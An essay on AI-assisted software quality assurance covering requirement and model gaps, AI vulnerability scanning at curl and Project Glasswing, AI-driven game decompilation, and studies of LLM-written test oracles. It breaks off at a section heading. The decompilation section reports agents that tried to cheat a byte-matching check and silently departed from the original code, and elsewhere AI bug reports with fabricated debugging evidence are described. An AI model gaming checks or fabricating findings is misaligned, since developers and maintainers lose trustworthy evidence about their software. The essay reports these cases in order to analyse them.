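# Using AI to check software, and which quality decisions should stay with people

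## What does it mean to assure the quality of software?

Software quality assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a program does what it should. Testing is the best-known part, but the work also includes reading code, analysing it with other programs, proving mathematically that it has certain properties, trying the program out with customers and monitoring it in use. For decades, people did most of the thinking and used machines to run the tests. AI systems now write tests, look for bugs, comment on proposed changes and construct proofs, so organisations that build software have to decide which parts of the work to leave with people.

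In its wider sense, "quality assurance" covers both preventing defects and finding them. IBM's *Finding the right balance in AI-assisted QA in software testing* uses the term only for preventing defects by improving the way a team works, and calls the search for defects in a finished product "quality control".

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a program meets its requirements, which are recorded statements of what the software must or must not do. Validation means checking that, in real use, the program does what the people concerned want. The IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2024), a standard reference for the profession, explains verification as building the product correctly and validation as building the right product.

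The distinction between verification and validation is easy to lose. Right after explaining it, the *Guide* quotes a formal definition of validation as determining whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which sounds a lot like verification. The slip matters because requirements rarely record everything that people want, and the *Guide* itself makes software quality depend on how accurately the requirements represent what stakeholders need and expect. A stakeholder is a person entitled to judge how the software behaves, such as a user, an owner or someone acting for them. Stakeholders' intent is what they want the software to do, whether or not anyone has written it down.

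Take a shop that wants a program to handle refunds. The owner writes down three rules:

1. Refund the amount paid.
2. Refund only within 30 days.
3. Refund only once per order.

To verify the program, a tester might check that it refunds $40 on a $40 order, rejects a request made on day 45, and rejects a second request for an order it has already refunded. Suppose it passes these checks, but then a customer whose parcel spent five weeks in the post asks for a refund the day after it arrives. The program refuses because it counts the 30 days from the purchase, while the owner had always meant 30 days from delivery. The program has passed verification but fails validation, and no further checking against the three rules as the programmer read them would have found the problem.

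### The checks in use

Six kinds of check do most of the work, and a good result means something different for each.

| Check | How it works | What a good result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Someone runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones | The program behaved as expected on those inputs |
| Code review | Someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the team accepts it | A second reader saw no reason to block the change |
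| Static analysis | A tool examines the code without running it | The tool found none of the faults it looks for |
| Formal proof | A mathematical argument, usually machine-checked, links the program to a precise specification | The program meets that specification in every case the proof's assumptions allow |
| Acceptance testing | Customers or end users try the program on the tasks they wanted it for | These users were satisfied with what they saw |
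| Monitoring after release | Tools record what the program does in real use and raise alarms | The recorded behaviour has been acceptable so far |

Teams check software mainly by testing it, but they usually can't test every case. If orders at the shop run up to $1,000 in whole cents and requests can arrive on any day of a year, there are 36.5 million possible single requests. A computer could try them all. But rule 3 depends on what happened earlier, so testers also have to consider sequences of requests, and two in a row already make about 1.3 quadrillion pairs. So they test a sample. The IEEE Computer Society quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Each test also needs a test oracle, which is whatever decides if the result is right, and finding one can be harder than running the test. Teams keep old tests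 and rerun them after every change to catch regressions, which are changes that break something that worked before.

Static analysis and proof avoid the sampling problem. A static tool can find code that no input ever reaches, which no test can do by running the program. A proof can cover all 1.3 quadrillion pairs at once, provided somebody has turned "only once per order" into a specification, a set of requirements precise enough to check a program against. Neither method adds information about what the shop's owner wanted beyond what somebody put into the rules.

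Acceptance testing and monitoring do bring in such information. Monitoring takes place under the most realistic conditions, but by the time an alarm goes off, the money may have left the account. Many teams therefore release a new version to a small group of users first, a practice called canary release, and watch what happens before releasing it more widely.

All six checks predate AI coding tools, and practitioners seem content to keep them. In the focus group behind *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), participants agreed that automated tests, release pipelines and code analysis apply equally to AI-written and human-written code. This is one group's opinion, and it is sensible, but coding agents complicate it. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, changes, runs and tests code by itself to carry out a request, and it often writes both the program and its tests.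 Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that passing those tests is then no longer independent evidence, because the agent may have built the same misreading of the request into both.

### Three ways for an accepted program to be wrong

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses six letters to help distinguish things that can differ from one another.

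| Letter | Meaning | In the refund program |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | Intent: what stakeholders want the software to do | Whatever the owner would accept or reject on seeing it happen |
| *R* | Requirements: the recorded part of that intent | The three written rules |
| *M* | Environment model: the conditions assumed in checking | For example, a payment service that always answers promptly |
| *W* | The real world in which the program runs | The actual payment service, with its outages and delays |
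| *P* | The program, including its settings | The refund code |
| *E* | Evaluator: the whole procedure that accepts or rejects the program | The shop's tests and code review |

("Model" in this table has nothing to do with language models.) A developer or a coding agent writes *P*, runs the evaluator, reads the complaints, revises *P* and tries again, until

*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass.

During this loop, only *P* changes, while *R*, *M* and *E* stay fixed. The formula does not include *I* or *W*. A pass is evidence that the program meets the recorded requirements under the assumed conditions. The shop needs the program to do what the owner wants, with real customers and a real bank. There are three gaps between what a pass shows and what the shop needs.

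The most familiar gap is the evaluation gap, which is a failure to catch a violation of the recorded requirements under the assumed conditions. For example, if the programmer types 31 where the rule says 30, and the tests try only day 10 and day 45, the evaluator accepts a program that breaks rule 2 on day 31. Everything needed to catch the mistake was already written down, and one more test would have caught it. Krentsel and colleagues point out that this gap can in principle be closed completely, because for a fixed *R* and *M* a sound proof covers every case that *M* allows.

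Now suppose the code is right about the 30 days, and a customer returns a $2,400 sofa. The program sends the money within a second. It has followed all three rules, and the owner is horrified, because of course a person should look at a refund that size before it goes out. The difference between the recorded requirements and intent is the requirement gap. Krentsel and colleagues use nearly the same case, a stakeholder who sees the need for human approval only after the first four-figure refund has gone through, and they trace the gap to four sources:

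- Omission, as with the sofa.
- Ambiguity, as with 30 days from purchase or from delivery.
- Conflict. A customer returns one item of an order on Monday and the other on Thursday. Rule 1 suggests paying for both, and rule 3 forbids the second payment.
- Change. The shop extends its return period for Christmas and nobody updates the rule.

A coding agent can also make the problem worse by inventing a requirement. In another of the researchers' examples, an agent silently drops duplicate refund requests, which no stakeholder asked for. Rule 3 forbids paying twice, but the owner may well want the customer to get an explanation. The same researchers argue that outside narrowly bounded problems, nobody can certify that the requirement gap is closed, largely because people do not know all of what they want until they see it.

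The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in checking and those of the real world. In the shop's tests, a stand-in for the payment service answers every call immediately. The real service sometimes pays the customer but loses the reply. When that happens, the refund program stops waiting and tries again, so the customer gets the money twice. Rule 3 was clear and the tests exercised it, but never with a lost reply.

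Sion and April use an invented sample report to illustrate how the line between gaps depends on *M*. In the report, the verifier catches a payment request that times out and creates two transactions when retried. The report lists simultaneous retries across several running copies of the software as not verified, because the test environment cannot represent them. A double payment is an ordinary bug if the assumed conditions include its trigger and the evaluator could have caught it, but it is a model gap if those conditions omit the trigger.

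Telling the gaps apart matters mostly because each needs a different repair. For the mistyped 31, the programmer fixes the code and adds a test. For the sofa, somebody with the authority has to write a fourth rule, and the evaluator has to start checking it. For the lost reply, the team has to change its assumptions about the payment service and test the program against the new ones, perhaps also adding an alarm for double payments. Fixing one gap does not fix another, so testing with even the most realistic payment simulator would still let the sofa through.

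Any of the three gaps can lead to a false acceptance, in which the evaluator accepts a program that violates intent under some condition that could arise in use. A false acceptance may do no damage for years if, for example, nobody returns an expensive item. Software can also fail without a false acceptance, as when a program that did what the owner wanted in June becomes wrong in December because the return policy changed.

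The vocabulary is not settled in the literature. Sion and April count four gaps, including a separate "conformance gap" between the written specification and the program. They write *R* for what the stakeholder requires, which is closer to *I* above, and *W* for assumptions about the environment, which is *M* above. Their evaluation gap is the share of programs that pass the tests visible to the builder minus the share that pass hidden tests derived from the same specification.

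### Four jobs under one name

"Humans do the quality assurance" can refer to at least four jobs, and a different party could be responsible for each. IBM asks the usual question about AI, which is how much responsibility to delegate and where human expertise must remain central. That question treats quality assurance as a single quantity to divide between people and machines.

Finding defects is the most visible part of assuring quality, as when a person or a tool discovers that the refund program pays out on day 31. An organisation can require a person to do even this work. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) explains that the quality plan for MOOSE, a framework for scientific simulation, requires an independent human reviewer to perform verification and allows AI checks only to tidy up the material beforehand. Other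 teams let automated tools do most of the searching.

Setting the criteria means deciding what goes into *R*, including when the 30 days begin and how large a refund may be before a person has to review it. An AI system can draft such rules, and the drafts usually read well, but *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) warns that fluent wording may not match what stakeholders want. It calls for an explicit decision on whether each generated text is acceptable. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) leaves that decision to product owners, business stakeholders and others accountable for the relevant field.

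Judging the outcome means looking at what the program does and deciding whether it is what people wanted. This differs from the previous job in more than timing, because people can often recognise a wrong result they would never have thought to rule out in advance. The owner whose three rules didn't mention sofas can still object when the $2,400 goes out.

Answering for the release means standing behind the acceptance decision, which is the judgment that the software is good enough to release or rely on, and bearing the consequences if that judgment was wrong. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidelines explicitly assign this job to the human who submits the code. That person adds the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the contribution, which AI agents must not add, and takes full responsibility for the contribution, including reviewing whatever the AI wrote.

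Some commercial products already separate the job of judging software from the job of answering for it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents with their legal terms. The terms of one, Cursor, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, while its documentation describes a product that does the evaluation itself and records the result as an approval. Even a human approval is weak evidence of judgment. Farrag and Saber note that an approval on a pull request (a proposed change to a code base, submitted for review) records that someone with authority approved it, but not what that person understood.

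So people have to decide separately for each job whether to delegate it to AI, and the relevant evidence differs. For finding defects, the evidence is mostly measurements of how many real bugs an AI system catches, how many it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Who should set the criteria and answer for the release depends partly on who is entitled to decide and who can be held accountable, which counting bugs can't settle. An AI system could find defects better than any employee of the shop and still have no authority to decide when the 30 days begin. Judging the outcome is harder to assign because it requires both an accurate idea of what the owner wants and the right to speak for the owner.

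## Which checks can be handed to AI, and what makes them safe to hand over?

Finding defects is the easiest of the four jobs to hand to an AI system, because people can often check its findings themselves. If it reports that the refund program crashes on a certain request, anyone can send that request and see whether the program crashes. This check works even if the AI guessed or its explanation of the crash is wrong.

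Four kinds of evidence work like this:

- **A crash.** The program stops running, or a monitoring tool stops it for touching memory it has no business touching.
- **A working demonstration of a security flaw**, known as an exploit. If an attack on a test copy of the shop's system brings up another customer's address, the flaw is real.
- **A difference from a trusted reference program.** Say the shop is replacing an old refund program. A tester feeds the same requests to both programs and compares the payments, which is called differential testing.
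- **A broken explicit rule.** A script searches the payment log for any order that the program refunded twice.

A crash is a fault in almost any program, so a tool can look for crashes without knowing what the program is for. Differential testing, which compares the results of two programs, needs a reference that somebody trusts. If the old and new refund programs give different results, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. If both count the 30 days from the wrong date, their results match and the test misses the error.

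### From a suspicion to a failure anyone can rerun

Suppose a programmer wrote the refund program in C, a language that lets a program write past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of text. The program keeps the customer's reason for returning an item in a space that holds 255 characters. An AI search might go like this:

1. The AI reads the code and finds no check on the length of the reason before the program copies it. So far this is only a suspicion, since the check could be somewhere else.
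2. It writes a refund request with a reason 300 characters long.
3. It builds the program with a memory checker, a tool that halts a program when it writes outside its reserved space, and sends the request. The program halts, and the checker points to the line that copies the reason.
4. It sends the same request with a reason of 20 characters, which goes through normally. The length seems to be what matters.
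5. It adds a length check to a copy of the program and sends the long request again. This time nothing crashes.
6. It packs up the request, the exact version of the program and the commands it used. A developer runs them on another machine and gets the same crash.

Step 5 uses a repaired copy because a program can have several faults, and a crash alone doesn't show which one caused it. CyberGym, which tests AI models on 1,507 historical security flaws, uses the same control. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to make the program crash, and the crash counts only if it disappears in the version where developers fixed that flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the leading models cause a crash at least 95% of the time when a crash from any flaw counts.

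The developer's rerun in step 6 also matters because AI can make up evidence of a flaw. Daniel Stenberg is the lead maintainer of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, and for a long time people sent the project AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one in which the AI had made up a debugging session, the contents of the processor's registers, and the function that was supposed to contain the flaw. Such reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). Many reports now include a good reproducer, a file or set of commands that makes the failure happen again. Producing one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a flaw.

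At the end of step 6, the developer knows that the program has a fault and where it is, but not how much the fault matters. For example, if the shop's website cuts every reason off at 200 characters, no customer using the site can trigger the crash.

### Four conditions

An AI system that searches for faults can go wrong by reporting one that isn't there or by missing one that is. To tell whether a report is right, people need a definition of a fault and some way to apply it that doesn't rest on the AI's opinion. That gives four conditions for handing a check over safely:

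1. The criterion is explicit.
2. Independent evidence settles the verdict cheaply.
3. A false alarm costs little.
4. Someone will catch a missed fault later, or can undo the damage.

All four are matters of degree, and they interact. For example, if a machine can tell on its own whether each verdict is right, it can discard false alarms before anyone spends time on them.

### Is the criterion explicit?

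Checking whether a program writes outside its reserved memory is an easy case, because the rule is the same for every C program and a tool can apply it without knowing what the program is for. Deciding whether such a fault is a security vulnerability is much harder, even for experts.

In November 2026, curl received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to scan important open-source projects. The reports came with reproducers, and the maintainers assessed every one. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published their initial verdicts:

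| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

So the share of false alarms was 9% if any fault in curl counts as a real finding, and 89% if only vulnerabilities count. Rerunning a reproducer can show that something goes wrong, but whether an attacker could plausibly exploit it depends on how people use curl and on what the project counts as plausible. The maintainers were changing that standard at the time, classing far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs when they might once have called them low-severity vulnerabilities. The standard is hard to apply even when the policy stays the same. In his *Daniel's week* email of April 18, 2026, Stenberg described confirming a vulnerability on the Friday afternoon and then retracting it as "just a bug".

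Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in critical software before attackers do, produced a larger sample. Anthropic's AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reports that security experts had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, with six independent firms doing most of the work. Of the 1,752, the experts found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic projected from this that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity, which assumes that the 4,450 unchecked reports resemble the checked ones.

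Curl's much lower confirmation rate is consistent with this. Experts had already audited curl's code unusually heavily, and OSS-Scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low in severity, where vulnerabilities are hard to distinguish from ordinary bugs. In both samples, the AI was much better at finding faults than at judging how serious they were. Stenberg adds that human reporters also have trouble judging severity. On this evidence, a team can let AI find and reproduce faults, but it still needs someone who knows how people use the software to decide which findings are urgent.

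### Does independent evidence settle it cheaply?

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games can check their work unusually well, by comparing it byte for byte with the original. A game ships as machine code, which is nearly unreadable, and turning it back into source code is called decompilation. In *matching* decompilation, the new source code must produce exactly the same bytes as the shipped game when compiled with the original compiler and settings. An AI agent can therefore write a function, compile it, compare the bytes and try again for hours without a person checking the results. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from October 2026, attributes much of the recent burst of rebuilt games to this "answer key", though many of the projects also built on five or six years of volunteers' work.

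The method is similar to differential testing, but stricter. Running two programs side by side can miss differences that appear only on inputs nobody tried. Matching catches those differences too, because it compares the machine code itself.

In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes how his team used AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter, initially without such a check. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009). In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it, and they got through about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game launched, showed its main menu and loaded maps, and its code was easy to read, so the team believed the work was good.

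In rewriting the game, the agents had used wrong data types, invented some logic and left out other logic that they considered unnecessary. In one place they had replaced a simple memory read with a lookup that was orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent caught some bugs but let much of this through. When a worker agent had left a comment justifying a departure from the original, the reviewer tended to accept the comment instead of checking the original game. Heumann puts most of the blame on his own team, which had never defined "correct". The team also wanted to modernise the game, so the reviewer had no firm basis for calling a departure a mistake.

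The team then added an automatic comparison with the original game. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents at first tried to cheat it. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check while defeating its purpose. By October, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The 16% that were present but didn't match may or may not be faulty, because a compiler can turn equivalent source code into different bytes. A match is therefore much stronger evidence that a function is correct than a mismatch is that it's faulty.

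The attempted cheating shows that evidence is independent only if the AI can't change the check or what the check compares against. If the shop's coding agent can edit the old refund program's recorded payments, a match between those records and the new program's payments isn't evidence that the new program is correct.

For security flaws, a working exploit can serve as the check that matching bytes provide for games. Epoch AI, a research group, assessed exploiting flaws separately from finding them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The group was less sure about finding flaws. In May 2026, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 262% above the 2025 level, but Glasswing had also provided up to $100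 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

Being able to build exploits still helps a model search for vulnerabilities, because it can test a suspected flaw before reporting it. Epoch AI gives this as part of the reason users of Mythos Preview reported few false positives.

### What does a false alarm cost?

In the game project, a failed match uses some computing time and the agent tries again, but at curl a person has to read the report.

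Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, counted three or four security reports a week, assessed by a team of seven experienced maintainers. By October 2026 curl was, for a time, receiving about ten a day, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 24 describes most of a week spent sorting them out. He estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a nonexistent function, but has to understand a plausible one before judging it. AI-written reports also take longer to assess because they now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves.

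The human time spent per confirmed vulnerability is the time per report divided by the share of reports that the team confirms. In spring 2026 that share was 15–16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog. At three hours a report, near the low end of "hours to days", that comes to about 20 hours. At the OSS-Scanner batch's 11%, it is 27 hours. These figures slightly understate the value of the AI's reports, because the ordinary bugs among them are worth fixing too.

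Stenberg's slides include a starker example from Contrast Security, a security company. An AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times the price of the scan. The half hour looks like an assumption rather than a measurement. A sensible team would start with the 1,000 findings that the scan rated high in severity, but at that rate those alone would take 500 hours.

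At Glasswing, too, finding flaws is now faster than patching them. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Timing explains part of the gap, since many of the reports were recent and a patch takes two weeks on average. But some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down.

To cope with the flood of reports, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in February. In October it decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes this change entirely to the number of reports. He has also said curl might leave OSS-Scanner if its findings stay this trivial.

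False alarms take time to sort from real reports, and they can also do harm. How much harm depends a great deal on what happens automatically after them. The "completely wrong" report in the November batch recommended replacing curl's correct code with code that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer read the report, so it did no harm. In a team that lets an AI apply its own security patches unread, the same false alarm could have created a real vulnerability.

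### What happens to the faults it misses?

People can count false alarms by checking the reports, but they can't count missed faults the same way because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real program. Benchmarks don't help much with this. When Epoch AI looked in June, it found none for discovering vulnerabilities in source code that were still hard enough to distinguish the best models.

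An AI scan that finds few flaws can be weak evidence that software is secure. In the spring, Mythos Preview's scan of curl turned up one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives. Several AI scanners had already checked the code, and Epoch AI took the result as a sign that they had found whatever Mythos Preview could find. In October, however, curl shipped a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that one was serious enough for the project to bring the release forward by a few weeks. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of November 14 mentions that Anthropic itself had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl. Some of these flaws may have been new, and the tools and the effort put into using them had changed since spring, but it would still have been a serious mistake to treat the spring result as showing that curl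 was secure.

How much a missed problem matters depends on what the AI scan replaced. A team that adds the scan to its existing checks is no worse off when the AI overlooks something. If the team cancels its yearly human audit because the scan found nothing, it needs another way to catch what the scan missed or to reverse the damage.

Handing a check to AI is safer when people can notice and correct the faults it misses. If hobbyists rebuild a game and it draws a wall in the wrong colour, a player will notice and the hobbyists can publish a correction. If a shop's refund program underpays by a cent and only 50 customers have been given access to it, the owner can send them the missing cents. But if the program leaks customers' home addresses, the shop can't take them back, and it may never learn that the leak happened. For faults like that, an AI search is well worth adding to the other checks,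 but it shouldn't replace them.

### Passing every check with the wrong program

Suppose the shop does all of this well. The new refund program never writes outside its memory, no attack on it succeeds, no order gets two refunds, and it agrees with the old program on every request from the past year. It can still refuse a refund to a customer whose parcel spent five weeks in the post, because the old program did so too, and it can still refund $2,400 for a sofa within a second. Neither would show up as a crash, exploit, mismatch or broken rule, so a longer AI search for those things wouldn't find them.

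Stenberg noticed that AI systems tend to report problems in curl that no user has ever run into, whereas users write in when curl does something they didn't expect or doesn't do what they wanted. More scanning produces more reports of theoretical problems, but it doesn't replace users' complaints.

The game projects have the same limit, even though their check is nearly as good as a check can be. A perfect match also reproduces the original game's bugs. Heumann's team had wanted to fix bugs and security flaws and make the game run on Linux, on macOS and in a browser, but put modernisation and portability aside to concentrate on reproducing the original behaviour. Matching bytes don't guarantee good source code either. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, quotes the decompiler Chris Lewis, who also wants the code to look like something a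 developer of the period would plausibly have written.

The website decomp.dev tracked how much of each game people had decompiled, and its administrator meant the rising percentages to keep volunteers motivated. In October 2026 the administrator announced that the site would close, complaining of "half-baked" versions of games rushed out by opportunists and of people who used large amounts of AI just to raise the percentages (quoted in Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

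## Can AI decide what the right result of a test is?

An AI system can easily write a test that sends the refund program a request on day 31 and records the answer, but it is harder to find a reliable way to judge whether that answer is right. Testers call this the test oracle problem, and it is much older than AI.

In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) illustrate the problem of knowing a test's right result with a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "no" for 1900. To judge that result, a tester has to know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but most programs have no such reference, and working out the right results by hand takes a lot of work.

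### Four kinds of oracle

The refund program with the mistyped 31 accepts a request on day 31, although rule 2 allows only 30 days. Whether the program passes its test depends on which oracle is used.

| Oracle | Where the right result comes from | Verdict on the day-31 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | What holds for almost any program, such as that it must not crash | Pass, because nothing crashed |
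| Regression | What the program did before | Pass, if the earlier version had the same mistake |
| Specified | A recorded requirement | Fail, because of rule 2 |
| Human | A person's judgment of the result | Fail, if the person knows the policy and looks at this case |

Regression oracles catch new mistakes but accept any that were there from the start. A specified oracle catches the day-31 fault, but it is only as reliable as the rule it is based on, and rule 2 still leaves unclear whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery.

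AI adds another possible source for the right result, which is what the model learned in training. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of AI-based oracles. In 35, the main authority was a written description of what the program should do; in 17, it was the existing code or its tests; and in another 17, it was the model's own knowledge. Just over half of the 83 used no specification. The reviewers suggest asking what one would cite to defend an oracle's verdict. Citing the model's knowledge is good enough for leap years, because the rule is public and the same everywhere, but refund periods differ from shop to shop, so the model can only guess.

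### How a test can protect a fault

Suppose a coding agent gets the refund code without the three rules, and an instruction to write tests. The line that matters is:

`accept = days_since_purchase <= 31`

The agent works out what this line does and writes two tests, which require the program to accept a request on day 31 and refuse one on day 32. Both tests pass, so the boundary looks carefully tested. A month later, a programmer spots the mistake and changes 31 to 30. The day-31 test then fails, which wrongly suggests that the programmer broke working code.

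The agent's test records the program's *actual* behaviour instead of checking for the *expected* behaviour, as a useful test would. If the agent had worked from rule 2, its test would have required a refusal on day 31 and exposed the fault at once.

Older test generators such as EvoSuite are designed to record what the current program actually does, on the assumption that it is right. Researchers hoped language models would do better, since names and comments in code often hint at what the programmer meant. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) examined this in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, using code from 24 Java projects. In the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, they showed the model some code, which in some cases contained planted faults, and an assertion, the line of a test that states the expected result. They then asked the model if the assertion was correct.

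The model recognised 41–46% of the correct assertions, depending on the prompt, when the code was right, but only 32–37% when it was faulty. In one case it rejected the right value on the grounds that the method was "expected to return -2", a number it had taken from the code. Descriptive names helped in a separate set of tests, where accuracy was 43–53% with the developers' own names and 28–43% with meaningless ones.

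The researchers concluded that the model leaned towards the code's actual behaviour. That is probably right, but faulty code also made the model reject more of the *wrong* assertions, so it may partly have become more likely to reject any assertion. The model, GPT-3.5, is several generations old, and the study matters now mainly because it separated describing what code does from identifying what it should do, which people had been treating as one ability.

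### Planting faults to see whether the tests notice

Mutation testing is the standard way to measure how good a set of tests is. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small planted fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant has "killed" it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

Say the refund line now correctly reads `<= 30`, and the only tests try day 10 and day 45.

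| Mutant | What changes | Do the two tests notice? |
|---|---|---|
| `<= 31` | The program accepts day 31 | No |
| `< 30` | The program refuses day 30 | No |
| `>= 30` | The program refuses early requests and accepts late ones | Yes |
| `< 31` | Nothing, because days are whole numbers | No test could |

The score is one out of four. Adding tests for days 30 and 31 raises it to three out of four, the highest possible, because the last row is an equivalent mutant, one that behaves exactly like the original. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) points out that no method can identify every equivalent mutant in every program. These mutants waste time and distort the score, although industrial reports suggest that they aren't the main obstacle to companies using mutation testing. Other obstacles are the large amount of computing it needs and the difficulty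 of fitting it into developers' routines.

AI can make the planted faults more relevant. Engineers at Meta have used a system called ACH, which uses a language model to plant faults related to a particular concern and then generates tests that catch them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) argues that engineers' time is better spent explaining what worries them than writing test cases. The shop owner, for example, might say "I'm afraid of paying twice" and let the system create the faults and tests.

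A language model costs more per planted fault than a simple rule-based tool. But reviewing useless faults takes people's time, and *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) argues that AI costs less per useful fault. The model also plants subtler faults when it is shown the existing tests. Even so, the paper recommends that developers inspect the model's output and treat it as suggestions for stronger tests.

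Mutation testing measures how well tests detect changes to the current program, even if that program is wrong, so a test that enforces a fault can raise the score. In the earlier example, the faulty line is `<= 31` and the agent wrote tests for days 31 and 32. If the tool happens to change 31 to 30, it produces the correct program. The agent's day-31 test then fails, and the mutation score goes up.

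This affects how to read one of the most encouraging results on AI-written oracles. In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025) collected 13,866 assertions from 135 Java projects, removed each one, and asked ten openly available models to supply it. Developers had written all the assertions after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. On four of the projects, the average mutation score was 43% with assertions from one of the best models, 45% with the developers' own, and 19% with none.

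The evidence for a near tie is weaker than it looks. The four projects involved only 79 AI-written assertions, of which 32 didn't compile and 8 failed. The researchers had to discard those 40 because the mutation tool accepts only tests that pass on the current program. One project, where the AI beat the developers by 79% to 61%, also raises the AI's average. Without it, the scores are 31% for the AI and 40% for the developers.

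More importantly, an assertion that exposed a real fault in the present program would have failed and been discarded with the other failures. (The researchers checked the eight failed assertions by hand, and all were wrong.) So the experiment measured how well AI can protect behaviour that everyone already assumes is right. That is useful for regression testing, but it doesn't show whether AI would notice that day 31 is wrong.

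### When the code is already wrong

In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) took 36 real Java bugs, each with a test that exposes it. They removed the assertion from each test and asked a model to write a new one. The test already triggered the bug, so the model only had to supply the right result. The model succeeded if the completed test failed on the buggy program and passed on the repaired one.

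One of the bugs was in jsoup, a library for handling web pages. According to a comment above the code, it makes a "deep copy" of a list of permitted page elements, so later changes to the original shouldn't affect the copy, but they did. A model that relies on the comment will treat an independent copy as the correct result, while one that traces the code may treat the carried-over changes as correct.

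The two models in the experiment, GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, were already old. They succeeded in 41% of runs when they were given only the test, and in 54% when they were also given the whole class, the unit of code that contains the bug. The overall gain came from more tests compiling, 76% instead of 49%. Among tests that compiled, the success rate fell from about 83% to 70%. This comparison alone can't show that faulty code misleads a model, because the tests that compile without the extra code may be the easier ones.

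Two studies from July 2026 test that. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) gave 11 models from 2025 the buggy and fixed versions of 318 Java methods. They counted a test as "misguided" if it passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one, like the agent's day-31 test. When given the buggy code, the models wrote significantly more misguided tests, and fewer that found the bug, than when given the fixed code.

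Their remedy is to have the model first describe what the code is meant to do, then write the tests from that description without seeing the code. Adding the description without removing the code didn't help much. A description based on faulty code can still reveal the fault because summarising often drops the faulty detail. In one example, a method for comparing the contents of two pieces of text wrongly treated "abc" as different from "abc" when Java stored them in different formats. The model given the code wrote a test requiring this mistake, while the model given only the description wrote a test requiring the two to be equal, and found the bug.

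The remedy probably wouldn't help with the refund program. "Accepts requests for up to 31 days" is a natural description of the faulty line, and nothing in the code suggests that the number should be 30.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much it helps to write tests independently of the code. They had five mostly small models write solutions to programming exercises, kept faulty ones, and had the models write tests. Tests written from the exercise text, without the faulty code, caught 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Having the model reason step by step made no difference.

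Both figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to detect, so neither shows how often faults would be detected in everyday work. The gap between them suggests that a team should have its tests written from the request, preferably before the code exists and by an agent that never sees it.

### How much "all tests pass" is worth

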